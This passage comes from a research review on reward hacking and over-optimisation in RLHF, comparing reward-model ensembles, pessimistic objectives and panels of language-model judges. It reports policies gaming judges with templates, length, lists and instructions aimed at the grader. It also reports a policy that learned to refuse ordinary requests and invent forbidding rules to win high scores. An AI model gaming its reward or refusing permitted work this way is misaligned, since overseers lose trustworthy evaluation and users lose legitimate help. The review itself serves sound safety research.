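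With large reward models, the mean performed best and the minimum worst among the pretraining ensembles. On Helpfulness, the mean gained 3.7 points over a single reward model and the minimum gained 1.3, about a third as much. With small reward models on TL;DR, the conservative rules did slightly better than the mean. The Google team suggests that high variance may be a bigger problem in that setting.

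The minimum of several judges' scores can be a noisier way to rank answers than their mean. Suppose that five judges have independent, normally distributed errors with a variance of 1. The mean then has an error variance of 0.20, while the minimum has one of 0.45, about as noisy as the mean of two judges. The minimum is also lower on average, but that does not affect the ranking. Using the minimum helps when one judge is sometimes wildly wrong, but otherwise it discards much of the information in the other judges' scores.

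Reinforcement learning gave clearer evidence of over-optimisation. The team trained a separate policy for each strength of KL penalty, and T5-XXL scored the results. The following scores are for the small reward models on Helpfulness:

| Reward | KL penalty 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

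The ensembles tolerated a weaker penalty than the single reward model, but their scores eventually fell too. Subtracting the standard deviation did not prevent this, and at the weakest penalty it did worse than the plain mean. The same happened with small reward models on TL;DR. With the larger reward models, the pretraining ensembles' scores did not fall at any penalty the team tried.

### The hacks that survived

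Answers can score higher with T5-XXL without being good, so the team also looked at how the text changed during training. For this analysis, they used pretraining ensembles of 770-million-parameter reward models and averaged their scores.

On Helpfulness, the policy turned about half of its answers into lists. Only about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data were lists, and the figure was similar for preferred and rejected answers, so people had shown no preference for them. On TL;DR, the summaries and the longest passage copied from the post both doubled in length. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but the trained policy went far beyond anything in the data. On XSum/NLI, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to contradict the article.

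The Google team also trained policies on the individual members of each ensemble. These policies' summaries changed in the same direction as the ensemble's, so averaging could not help. The team argues that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data but underestimate it far from that boundary. Training can push a policy into these distant regions, where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

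Lists are a partial exception. Three of the five judges, when used alone, led to about as many lists as the ensemble did, which implies that the other two rewarded lists less. If those two did not favour lists, the minimum might have limited them, but the team tracked these features only for the mean. The minimum seems less likely to have stopped the summaries from growing, since all five judges pushed towards longer ones.

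### Why the two studies disagree

The labels are probably the most important difference. Coste and colleagues created noise by flipping labels at random, which does not favour lists, length or any other feature. Reward models with different seeds may overfit such noise in different ways, so combining them helps. Human preference labels contain real tendencies, such as the slight preference for longer summaries, and every reward model trained on them can learn and exaggerate the same tendency.

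The synthetic design also cannot reveal a bias that the gold judge itself learned from people, such as a liking for long answers.

Ensemble diversity does not explain the disagreement. Coste and colleagues reported the more positive result even though they varied only the fine-tuning seed, which *Helping or Herding?* found to be the weaker source of diversity.

Training length may have played a part. Coste and colleagues measured the gold score and KL divergence at successive points in one run, usually of 3,000 steps. The Google team trained each policy for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence. The Google team argues that a half-trained policy does not show how much reward is available at a given divergence. A policy stopped early may also not yet have found a hack. However, Coste and colleagues' ensembles stayed stable for 10,000 steps, though a step is not the same amount of training in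 the two studies.

The Google team's evaluator, T5-XXL, also overestimated the policies' quality. It was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it could share their errors. The team therefore repeated the comparison for the largest reward models using PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not been trained on that data. Ensembles still did better than single reward models, but the new evaluation showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from their starting point.

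Neither study varied these conditions separately, so their relative importance is uncertain. The results are still compatible, because conservative objectives help when the judges' errors differ, as they mostly did in the synthetic experiments, and fail when every judge learns the same error from human data.

### When the worst-case guarantee holds

Taking the minimum score across the judges gives the protection that Coste and colleagues claim only if, for every answer the policy can find, at least one judge does not overrate it. This can be a different judge for each answer, but if all five overrate even one kind of answer, the guarantee fails.

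Judges often all overrate the same answer, even when their errors are independent. Suppose each of five judges overrates half of all answers. If their errors are independent, all five overrate 1 answer in 32, or about 390 of 12,500 candidates. If their errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between judges, all five overrate 1 answer in 6, or about 2,080 candidates.

The size of the shared overestimate matters more than its frequency. The next figures, in standard deviations of one judge's error, give the level that the lowest error exceeds on one answer in 12,500:

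| Judges | Lowest error exceeds |
|---|---|
| One judge | 3.8 |
| Five judges, correlation 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Five independent judges | 1.0 |

Taking the minimum score across the ensemble considerably reduces how much a response can be overrated when the reward models' errors are independent, and much less when they are correlated. Some overrating may remain in either case.

The PPO runs without a KL penalty are a direct test, and the gold score fell in them even when the objective was the minimum of the five judges' scores. Either the policy had learned to give answers that all five judges overrated, or it had moved from good answers that one judge underrated to worse answers on which the judges agreed. The guarantee allows the second case, as in the example of four invented answers earlier.

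### Cheaper ensembles

Five reward models need up to five times as much memory and computation as one, and pretraining each separately takes far more computation. *Helping or Herding?* points to two designs that need fewer resources. Zhai and colleagues (2023) built ensembles with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained model and trains only small added matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 trains about 65,000 numbers instead of the matrix's 16.8 million. Several judges can then share one large model in memory, although each still has to score the answer.

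WARM, a method that Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, averages the weights of several reward models into one model that takes no more compute to run than any of them. Merging also removes the disagreement between the models, so a developer can no longer take the minimum of their scores or penalise the variance.

Both designs make ensembles practical, but they vary only the fine-tuning. They therefore lack the additional diversity that comes from different pretraining, and do little about errors that the members inherit from their shared base model.

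### A reward model trained to be pessimistic

Other methods keep one reward model and add the caution elsewhere. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train the reward model against its own favourite answers. For each prompt, they draw 64 answers from a starting policy and pick the one that the current reward model scores highest. They then update the reward model to minimise

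(score of the picked answer − score of a reference answer) + β × error on the preference data

The part in brackets lowers the scores of answers that the search selects. The rest of the objective keeps the reward model consistent with the human comparisons, so it cannot give every selected answer a low score. A high score falls if the data do not support it. After each update, the search may select a different answer, and the process repeats.

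They tested this on TL;DR with a policy and reward model of 1 billion parameters each. A larger language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, compared the policy's summaries with human ones. The win rates after PPO were as follows, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets:

| Reward model | No KL penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.2% (192.6) | 40.2% (9.2) |
| Pessimistic | 40.8% (114.0) | 36.0% (11.6) |

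Without a KL penalty, training with pessimism produced a good policy, while training without it produced a useless one. The good policy had also moved a long way from its starting point, so a large divergence does not by itself prove that a policy has gone wrong. But an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty scored only 0.6 points lower than pessimism alone, a gap too small to mean much. Combining pessimism with a KL penalty scored 4.8 points lower than pessimism alone.

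The method did better in other comparisons. In best-of-64 sampling, it raised the win rate from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent. When the task was to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, it scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty. The model that measured sentiment in that task had also produced the preference labels, so there was no human bias to exploit.

The term that keeps the reward model consistent with human comparisons also preserves any bias in them. If people slightly preferred long summaries, this term encourages a pessimistic reward model to keep rewarding length. Xu and colleagues' theoretical guarantee therefore assumes that the model can represent the true reward and that the data cover the good policies.

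### Limiting how much selection can favour one answer

The divergence penalties discussed so far act during training. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, instead use one to choose among finished answers. Their theory explains why plain best-of-n search becomes risky.

Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's answers. A selection method makes some answers more likely than they were. Let C be the average of this increase, as a ratio, over the answers the method returns. The reward model's average error on those answers, ignoring its sign, is then at most

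√C × ε

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely, so C can grow as large as n and the limit as large as √n × ε. Huang and colleagues prove that losses of about this size can occur. Even with the best choice of n, the worst-case loss of best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3). The worst-case loss of their method shrinks in proportion to ε, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Ignoring constants, if ε is 0.001, the worst-case loss is 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for their method.

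They achieve this by penalising C directly. The penalty is the *chi-squared divergence*, which here equals (C − 1)/2, multiplied by a strength β. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by

max{0, (score − λ)/β}

λ is a cut-off chosen so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Answers that score below it disappear, and above it the multiplier rises in a straight line with the score. Under a KL penalty the multiplier is exponential in the score instead, so one very high score can dominate.

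Suppose a starting policy gives a worthless answer with a score of 1.0 on 1 per cent of attempts and an ordinary answer with a score of 0.5 on the rest. Best-of-1,000 sampling returns the worthless answer almost every time. With a penalty strength of 0.1, a KL-penalised policy returns it 60 per cent of the time and a chi-squared-penalised policy 6 per cent. But the chi-squared penalty would also hold the high-scoring answer at 6 per cent if that answer were excellent, so it limits the benefit of correct scores as well as the harm from misleading ones.

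To sample from this policy, the algorithm draws a batch of answers, estimates the cut-off from their scores, and accepts each answer with a probability proportional to its multiplier. Drawing more answers makes the sample more accurate but does not make the selection greedier, because only β controls how cautious the selection is.

The experiments used a budget of 8,192 answers per prompt. With a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters and Phi-3-Mini as the policy, best-of-n lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6 per cent relative to the policy's ordinary answers, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 per cent. With a better reward model of 3 billion parameters, best-of-n beat the pessimistic method by 0.1 to 0.9 points on all three test sets.

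Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the comparison favoured the pessimistic method because Huang and colleagues tuned β but left n at its maximum. They suspect that the method's advantage is harder to see on tasks with only right and wrong answers, because their theory predicts that a well-chosen n is nearly optimal there. On this evidence, the method helps protect against a poor reward model but offers little with a good one.

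### Penalising answers the reward model finds unfamiliar

The chi-squared penalty ignores what an answer contains. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) call it overly conservative because it therefore holds back all unusual answers, including unusually good ones. They instead estimate how unfamiliar each answer is to the reward model. Block worked on both methods.

A reward model's inner layers represent each answer as a list of numbers. Yu and colleagues train a small second network to predict these numbers on typical answers from the policy. Its predictions are accurate on familiar text but tend to be worse on unfamiliar text. Yu and colleagues use the squared prediction error as a penalty on the reward model's score, whereas reinforcement learning researchers have long used such errors as a bonus to encourage a system to explore new situations.

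Disagreement within an ensemble misses errors that all its reward models share. Measuring how far an answer lies from the preference data can warn of such an error, as long as the error leads to unusual answers. *Helping or Herding?* recommended work on methods that represent this distance.

They trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K questions and then tested it on that dataset and two harder ones. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for best-of-512 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy:

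| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline in accuracy. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent, then fell to 71.5 as the number of candidates grew. With the penalty added, it peaked at 82.6 and fell to 81.1, so some over-optimisation remained.

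The results on the two harder tests are less encouraging than they look, because the best method ignored the reward model's score and chose the most typical answer. This shows how bad the reward model was on these questions, but a method that picks only typical answers cannot find an unusually good one. A developer would also need to know in advance that the reward model was unreliable in order to choose this method.

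Formatting probably explains part of the gain. Most typical answers follow the required format, so the penalty favours answers that do. In one example, a long, wrong answer that ignored the format ranked first of 1,000 under the reward model and 996th with the penalty. In another, a short, correct and properly formatted answer moved from 976th to first. Favouring the format helps when a script reads the final number, but it is not the same as identifying correct reasoning.

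A more accurate second network did not work better. The two largest versions made about half the prediction error of the smaller ones on typical answers, but gave lower accuracy at 512 candidates (78.4 and 80.2 per cent, compared with 81.3 to 82.2). Yu and colleagues think the larger versions had also become too good at predicting unfamiliar text. The penalty may also miss confident wrong answers in ordinary prose, because they can look entirely familiar.

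### An ensemble of policies

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, relative to the starting model. This gives each answer an implied reward, proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. Errors in this implied reward can cause over-optimisation, as errors in a reward model can.

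Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, apply the minimum to DPO. They split the preference data into separate parts and train one policy on each, using LoRA to reduce compute. The combined policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability any member gives it. Before taking the minimum, they centre each member's implied reward for each prompt, because these rewards, like those from reward models, need a common midpoint.

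Leaving that correction aside, suppose there are three possible answers and two policies:

| Answer | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Lower value | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Each policy assigns high probability to one answer that the other considers unlikely, and the combined policy mostly gives answer B, which neither ranks first. This is good if each policy's top answer comes from noise in one part of the data. But if A is the best answer and only the first policy has learned this, combining them loses that knowledge.

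The system draws an answer from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy assigns it, divided by the probability the chosen policy assigns it. In the example, the lowest probabilities sum to 0.5, so the system needs two attempts on average. When the policies disagree more, this sum shrinks, and sampling takes more attempts and more computing time. Barla and colleagues also offer a faster approximation that works token by token.

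Training each member on separate data should make their errors less alike than changing the seed does, because a mislabelled pair can affect only one member. But each member also has less data to learn from. Coste and colleagues trained every reward model on all the data because smaller shares gave worse models. Barla and colleagues show theoretically that the best ensemble is the smallest one that still guarantees enough pessimism.

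Their guarantee covers a simplified setting with a finite list of prompts and answers, where the method performs comparably to any policy whose answers the data cover well. Ordinary DPO can fail in this setting unless the data cover every policy it might learn. They report consistent improvements over DPO on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and one of 34 billion. But splitting the data does not remove a preference that runs through all of it. If annotators everywhere favoured longer answers, each policy would learn to write them, and the lowest of the policies' probabilities would favour long answers too.

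## What happens when a model is trained against several language-model judges?

The reward models in the previous section's ensembles learned from the same kind of preference data, and many started from the same pretrained model. Prompted language models from different developers have less in common, so a trick that misleads one might fail on the others. Micah Rentschler and Jesse Roberts tested this in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, where the reward came from four language models at once.

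### Four evaluators and a late collapse

The policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, and it trained on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Each evaluator received a problem, the policy's solution and its final answer, but not the correct answer. The evaluator had to judge whether the answer was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes".

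With one evaluator, the policy judged its own solutions using its current weights, and its accuracy at first rose from about 30 per cent to more than 90. Training on the true answers did only slightly better. Rentschler and Roberts continued training long after accuracy had levelled off, and it then fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, and in many of them the policy repeated the final answer or stated that it was right without deriving it.

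To form the panel, Rentschler and Roberts added three evaluators from other developers, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo, and kept their weights fixed. The reward was the average of the four log-probabilities. It rose more smoothly than before, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had returned to empty templates, and they report that most of the evaluators scored these highly.

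Averaging log-probabilities is stricter than averaging probabilities. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so one very low probability pulls the whole reward down. Suppose three evaluators assign 0.99 to "Yes" and the fourth assigns 0.01. The plain average is 0.75, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. A solution to which all four assign 0.6 would earn more. The panel failed even though one evaluator could have outweighed the other three by firmly rejecting the templates.

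An evaluator's low score for templates discourages the policy from using them only if that evaluator scores real solutions higher. An evaluator that gives everything 0.01, for example, has no influence on training. So presumably no evaluator on the panel scored the templates far enough below real solutions to offset the other evaluators' scores.

The logarithm also makes the rising reward hard to interpret. Raising one evaluator's probability of "Yes" from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 0.58 to the average, while raising the other three from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.52. Much of a large gain could therefore come from an evaluator that still gives "Yes" a probability of 1 per cent.

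The plot of the collapse shows only the combined reward, so readers cannot tell from it which evaluator failed, or whether all four did. Two clues are available, but neither is conclusive. In shorter runs against one evaluator at a time, accuracy peaked and then declined under SmolLM3, which was on the panel, and under Gemma 3, which was not. The policy was also one of the four evaluators, so a quarter of the reward came from a judge that changed during training. Recording each evaluator's score would have taken almost no extra work, since the system computes all four anyway. Without such records, there is very little direct evidence about which member of a language-model panel a policy exploits.

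### Showing the evaluator a few true answers

Rentschler and Roberts also tried giving the evaluator the correct answer to a small fraction of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run with 10 per cent of the answers and declined only slightly with 1 per cent. These runs appear to have used the policy as its only evaluator, so they do not show how much this would help a panel.

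Surprisingly, known answers for only 1 per cent of the problems were nearly enough. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these answers anchor the evaluator's notion of correctness. The reward may also have helped, because it is a log-probability, which cannot rise above zero but can fall far below it. Suppose ordinary solutions already get a "Yes" probability of 0.95, which is a reward of −0.05. A template that raises this to 1 gains 0.05 on 99 per cent of the problems. If the template also leads to a wrong answer, and the evaluator can see the right one, the probability might drop to 0.001. The reward then falls by about 6.9 on 1 per cent of the problems, or 0.07 on average, so using the template lowers the average reward. The policy cannot limit the template to the unchecked problems, because only the evaluator sees the true answers.

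This explanation depends on Rentschler and Roberts having subtracted the group's mean from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO does divide, which would shrink these rare, large penalties to about the size of any other difference.

### When other judges reject what one judge accepts

Researchers can learn about panels with less compute by training a model against one judge and having others grade the same answers. If the others reject answers that the training judge accepts, adding those judges to the reward might have stopped the model from learning to fool the training judge in that way. This is an inference, because training the model against all the judges would push it towards different tricks.

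Mahmoud and colleagues collected the most detailed evidence of this kind, using rubrics. Their *exploitation rate* is the share of newly credited criteria, weighted by importance, that all three held-out judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) reject. Counting only new credits separates what the policy learns in training from what it could already do. Requiring three rejections makes the rate a cautious estimate.

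With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose in science from 63 to 75 per cent, as it had risen in medicine. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies were just as prone to exploit the weaker judge. Policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all began near 39 per cent in medicine and rose by about 25 points, although the larger ones scored better with the held-out judges.

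A panel of GPT-4o-mini and the three held-out models would have withheld every one of these credits under a majority or unanimity rule. An unweighted mean would have awarded a quarter of their value. On this evidence, adding strong judges to a weak one should remove many of the errors that a policy would otherwise exploit first.

The kinds of error are less encouraging. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size:

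- The criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some of them (36 per cent).
- The answer never stated or supported the required point, and the judge filled it in (35 per cent).
- The answer made a related claim, or merely touched on the topic (29 per cent).

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect the difficulty of checking rubrics rather than the blind spots of a particular model. If so, the members of a panel would tend to be lenient in the same ways. However, two judges can make the same kinds of error on different answers. Both judges also come from OpenAI, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, described the errors for the classification.

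The held-out judges also have limits. Each agreed with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97 per cent of criteria. On a separate set of answers that human experts had graded, each scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. That is roughly how well people agree with one another on such tasks, and GPT-OSS-120B did just as well. Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule out mistakes that all the judges share, and they ran each configuration only once.

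### The same rubric, the same mistake

Judges can make the same error because they follow the same instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three held-out models compare answers from the medical policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B with those from the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they did not.

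On a seven-point scale, the ratings without the rubric changed as follows:

| Property | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics probably caused this. About 90 per cent of their weight went to things an answer should contain and less than 9 per cent to things it should avoid or get right. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing every way it can be bloated or wrong. The policy learned to write answers 2.8 times as long, with more claims, including more false ones.

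Adding more models to the panel would not help here, since every judge would apply the same incomplete rubric. Studies that measure how correlated different models' errors are can miss this problem, because the error comes from the question put to the judges. However, the judges in the comparison without the rubric had instructions to count false claims and mark down padding, so part of the reversal reflects different priorities.

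Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a judge. They sample answers from the policy while it can see the rubric, then measure how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is hidden. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. Under the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking midway through the run, within 100 steps of the point where the held-out judges' scores peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. A developer could use this signal to decide when to stop training, but it would not show that the rubric is incomplete, because it relies on that rubric.

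### When other judges accept it too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a trick that worked on judges the policy had never trained against. They used the gold-judge design, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge scoring answers from 0 to 9. They used these scores to train smaller judges based on Qwen3 models, then trained each policy against one small judge for up to 1,200 steps.

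Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Policies trained against them over-optimised in the usual way, reaching nearly the maximum score from the training judge while the gold judge's score fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

Other small judges reasoned in writing before giving a score. They were trained first to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, a process called *distillation*, and then with reinforcement learning. Policies trained against these judges also scored very highly with the gold judge, which would usually count as a success in a gold-judge experiment.

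When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the Llama-3.1-8B policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and add text that praised the refusal or was disguised as something other than the answer. All 100 answers they inspected did this. The gold judge's instructions already warned against manipulation, and adding warnings about this exact pattern did not help.

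The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 is a standard judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The policy beat the baseline 89.6 per cent of the time on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 per cent, but only 39.1 per cent of the time on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, reached 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on hard prompts. Among other tactics, it added requirements that seemed to come from the user and that only its own answer met.

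If the small judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 had formed a panel, all three would probably have rated these answers highly, so neither taking the minimum score nor requiring a unanimous vote would have helped. This is an inference, because Liu and colleagues never used a panel as the reward. The result is also weaker evidence about panels drawn from different developers, since gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI. Policies based on two Qwen models did not do as well on Arena-Hard.

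The next table may help explain why the trick worked on the gold judge as well as the small judge. It gives each small judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers, where 100 means perfect agreement.

| Small judge | Agreement | Which judges the policy misled |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Small judge only |
| 14B, immediate score, rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Small judge only |
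| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Small judge only |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Small judge only |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Small judge and gold judge |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Small judge and gold judge |

The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differ by less than a point in agreement on ordinary answers, so agreement does not explain why only the distilled one led to tricks that also misled the gold judge. This is probably because a judge trained to reproduce another model's reasoning also picks up that model's weaknesses, which the policy can then discover by training against the judge. If so, a developer assembling a panel would want to know how each judge was trained, which correlation on ordinary answers might not reveal.

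The length of training mattered too. The gold judge's scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then shot up, which suggests the policies found the strategy only then. Rentschler and Roberts's panel also failed late. A panel that looks safe after a few hundred steps may not have faced enough optimisation yet.

### Which judge gives way first?

If a panel contains one weak judge, a policy should learn to exploit that judge first. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) examines how to identify the weak judge before training. Wang trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K against one judge at a time, in 12 combinations of policy and judge. The judges answered "Yes" or "No" without reasoning first and without access to the correct answer.

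Wang measured the increase in the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted, scaled so that 0 per cent means no change from the start and 100 per cent means that the judge accepts every wrong answer. The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33 per cent of the test problems before training. AUC is the probability that, before training, the judge scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

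| Judge | AUC | Steps to reach 50% | Level over steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 19 | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 19 | 98% | 9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 39 | 83% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 25 | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 26 | 82% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 44 | 67% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 119 in one run, never in three | 37% | 33% |

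Judges that were better at telling right from wrong at the start had lower final levels. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between AUC and the final level was −0.69, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.94 to −0.14. There was no clear correlation with the speed of the decline. Within each family the larger judge had the lower final level, but size alone predicts this level poorly, because the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended anywhere between 37 and 85 per cent.

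Another hypothesis is that the pace depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. Wang selected two comparisons in advance to test this. In one, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was further ahead of the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge was of the larger policy. Under this hypothesis, the smaller judge should have lasted at least as long, but it reached 50 per cent 3.5 times sooner. The other comparison also counted against the hypothesis. However, 12 combinations are too few to distinguish between the two explanations statistically.

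Wang also tried to predict the outcome for three new judges before training against them. The chosen predictor measured how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with the judge's score. It put two of the three pairs of judges in the right order, while plain AUC got all three right. A random ordering of three judges would be correct one time in six, so the test was inconclusive.

None of the policies clearly improved at mathematics. Training on the true answers with the same settings raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so that policy at least could have learned something. For the smaller policy, even true answers brought no detectable gain. Most of the answers that misled the judges were fluent solutions with a wrong set-up or an arithmetic slip, and not strange strings of text. (Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Wang's direction,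 and Wang checked the results.)

In the experiment closest to a panel, Wang did no further training but gave Llama-3.2-3B wrong answers that had misled the Qwen judges. For answers that had misled the smallest Qwen judge, Llama's level on the same adjusted scale was only 5 per cent with the small policy and −18 per cent with the larger one. The negative figure means that Llama accepted these answers less often than ordinary wrong answers. The level was higher, between 7 and 36 per cent, for answers that had misled the two larger Qwen judges, although some that had misled the 7-billion-parameter judge were correct answers that the grading script had misread.

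These results suggest, by inference, that a policy rewarded with a panel's mean score would first exploit the judge with the lowest AUC, and that a judge from another family would reject many of the resulting answers. The mistakes that strong judges still make may be more widely shared. That would fit the finding that more capable models make more similar errors, but the evidence here comes from only one small Llama judge.

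### Which trick does the policy find first?

Judges usually have several weaknesses, and a policy may never come across some of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) proposed a way to predict which weakness a policy will exploit first. Training can reinforce a trick only when the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates and call the result the trick's *exposure*. At 256 answers per training step, a trick that appears in 4 per cent of answers and succeeds 60 per cent of the time is rewarded about 6 times per step, compared with about 2 times for a trick that appears in 1 per cent and succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

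Lyu and colleagues tested this on 14 kinds of worthless answer that earlier researchers had found to mislead judges, such as bare symbols, unsupported claims of correctness and instructions addressed to the grader. The judges saw the correct answer and only had to compare it with the policy's. The policy almost never produced worthless answers of these kinds on its own (19 times in about 175,000 samples), and it did not exploit the judges in runs without added help. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned it on data containing each kind at a rate of 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent. They varied the rates between runs so that the frequency of each kind did not depend on how well it misled the judges.

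The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, and in 12 of those runs the policy learned to exploit a judge. In all 12, the first trick it learned was the one with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of the 12, and the trick that the policy produced most often came first in only 2.

Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions for ten more runs before starting them. In six, the fine-tuning data contained only two tricks, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of it, and predictions based on exposure were right every time about which trick would be exploited first. In the other four, a fixed rule rejected one trick, as a software patch might. Predictions based on exposure were right in three of these runs, and those based on acceptance alone were right in none. Blocking the trick that had been exploited first in an earlier run delayed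 exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps, after which the policy exploited another.

Accuracy on ordinary answers was again a misleading guide to how easily a judge could be exploited. One judge, a model fine-tuned to check mathematical answers, was more accurate than the model it came from (97.9 per cent against 93.3). Yet on hard problems the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one.

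Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Most answers to hard problems get no reward, so GRPO gives an accepted trick about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on easy ones. Exposure did not predict what happened after the first exploit. In several runs, the model later replaced its first trick with one the judge accepted more often.

All of this concerns single judges, but the same reasoning extends naturally to panels. Take two invented tricks and three judges. Trick A appears in 4 per cent of answers and convinces judge 1 nine times out of ten, but never the others. Trick B appears in 1 per cent and convinces all three judges together 60 per cent of the time. With 256 answers per step, the total reward from each is:

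| Combining rule | Trick A | Trick B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of three verdicts | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Majority | 0 | 1.5 |
| Unanimity | 0 | 1.5 |

If the judges' scores are averaged, the policy should find trick A first. Trick B could later replace it, if the policy still produces trick B, because each use scores 0.6 on average, compared with 0.3 for trick A. The panel would then fail first through one exploitable judge and later through an error the judges share. Voting prevents only the first of these failures.

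Requiring a unanimous vote could make training reinforce a trick that fools every judge more strongly. If unanimity lowers the share of answers that pass on hard problems from 20 to 10 per cent, the advantage of each passing answer in a group of eight rises from about 1.9 to 2.8. No experiment described here has tested this prediction on a panel of judges.

Policies do not find every weakness in a judge, at least in a run of normal length. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed in which researchers insert known biases into a rubric judge and watch whether a policy finds them. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), policies began to exploit six of eight such biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Policies took longer to exploit biases that were less closely tied to the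 task. A developer who tests a panel only for known biases could therefore spend effort on weaknesses that a policy would not find during training, and miss an unknown one that it exploits.

### When the votes come from the policy itself

Majority voting can also supply a reward without a separate judge. The policy answers the same question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. The reasoning is the same as in Condorcet's jury theorem.

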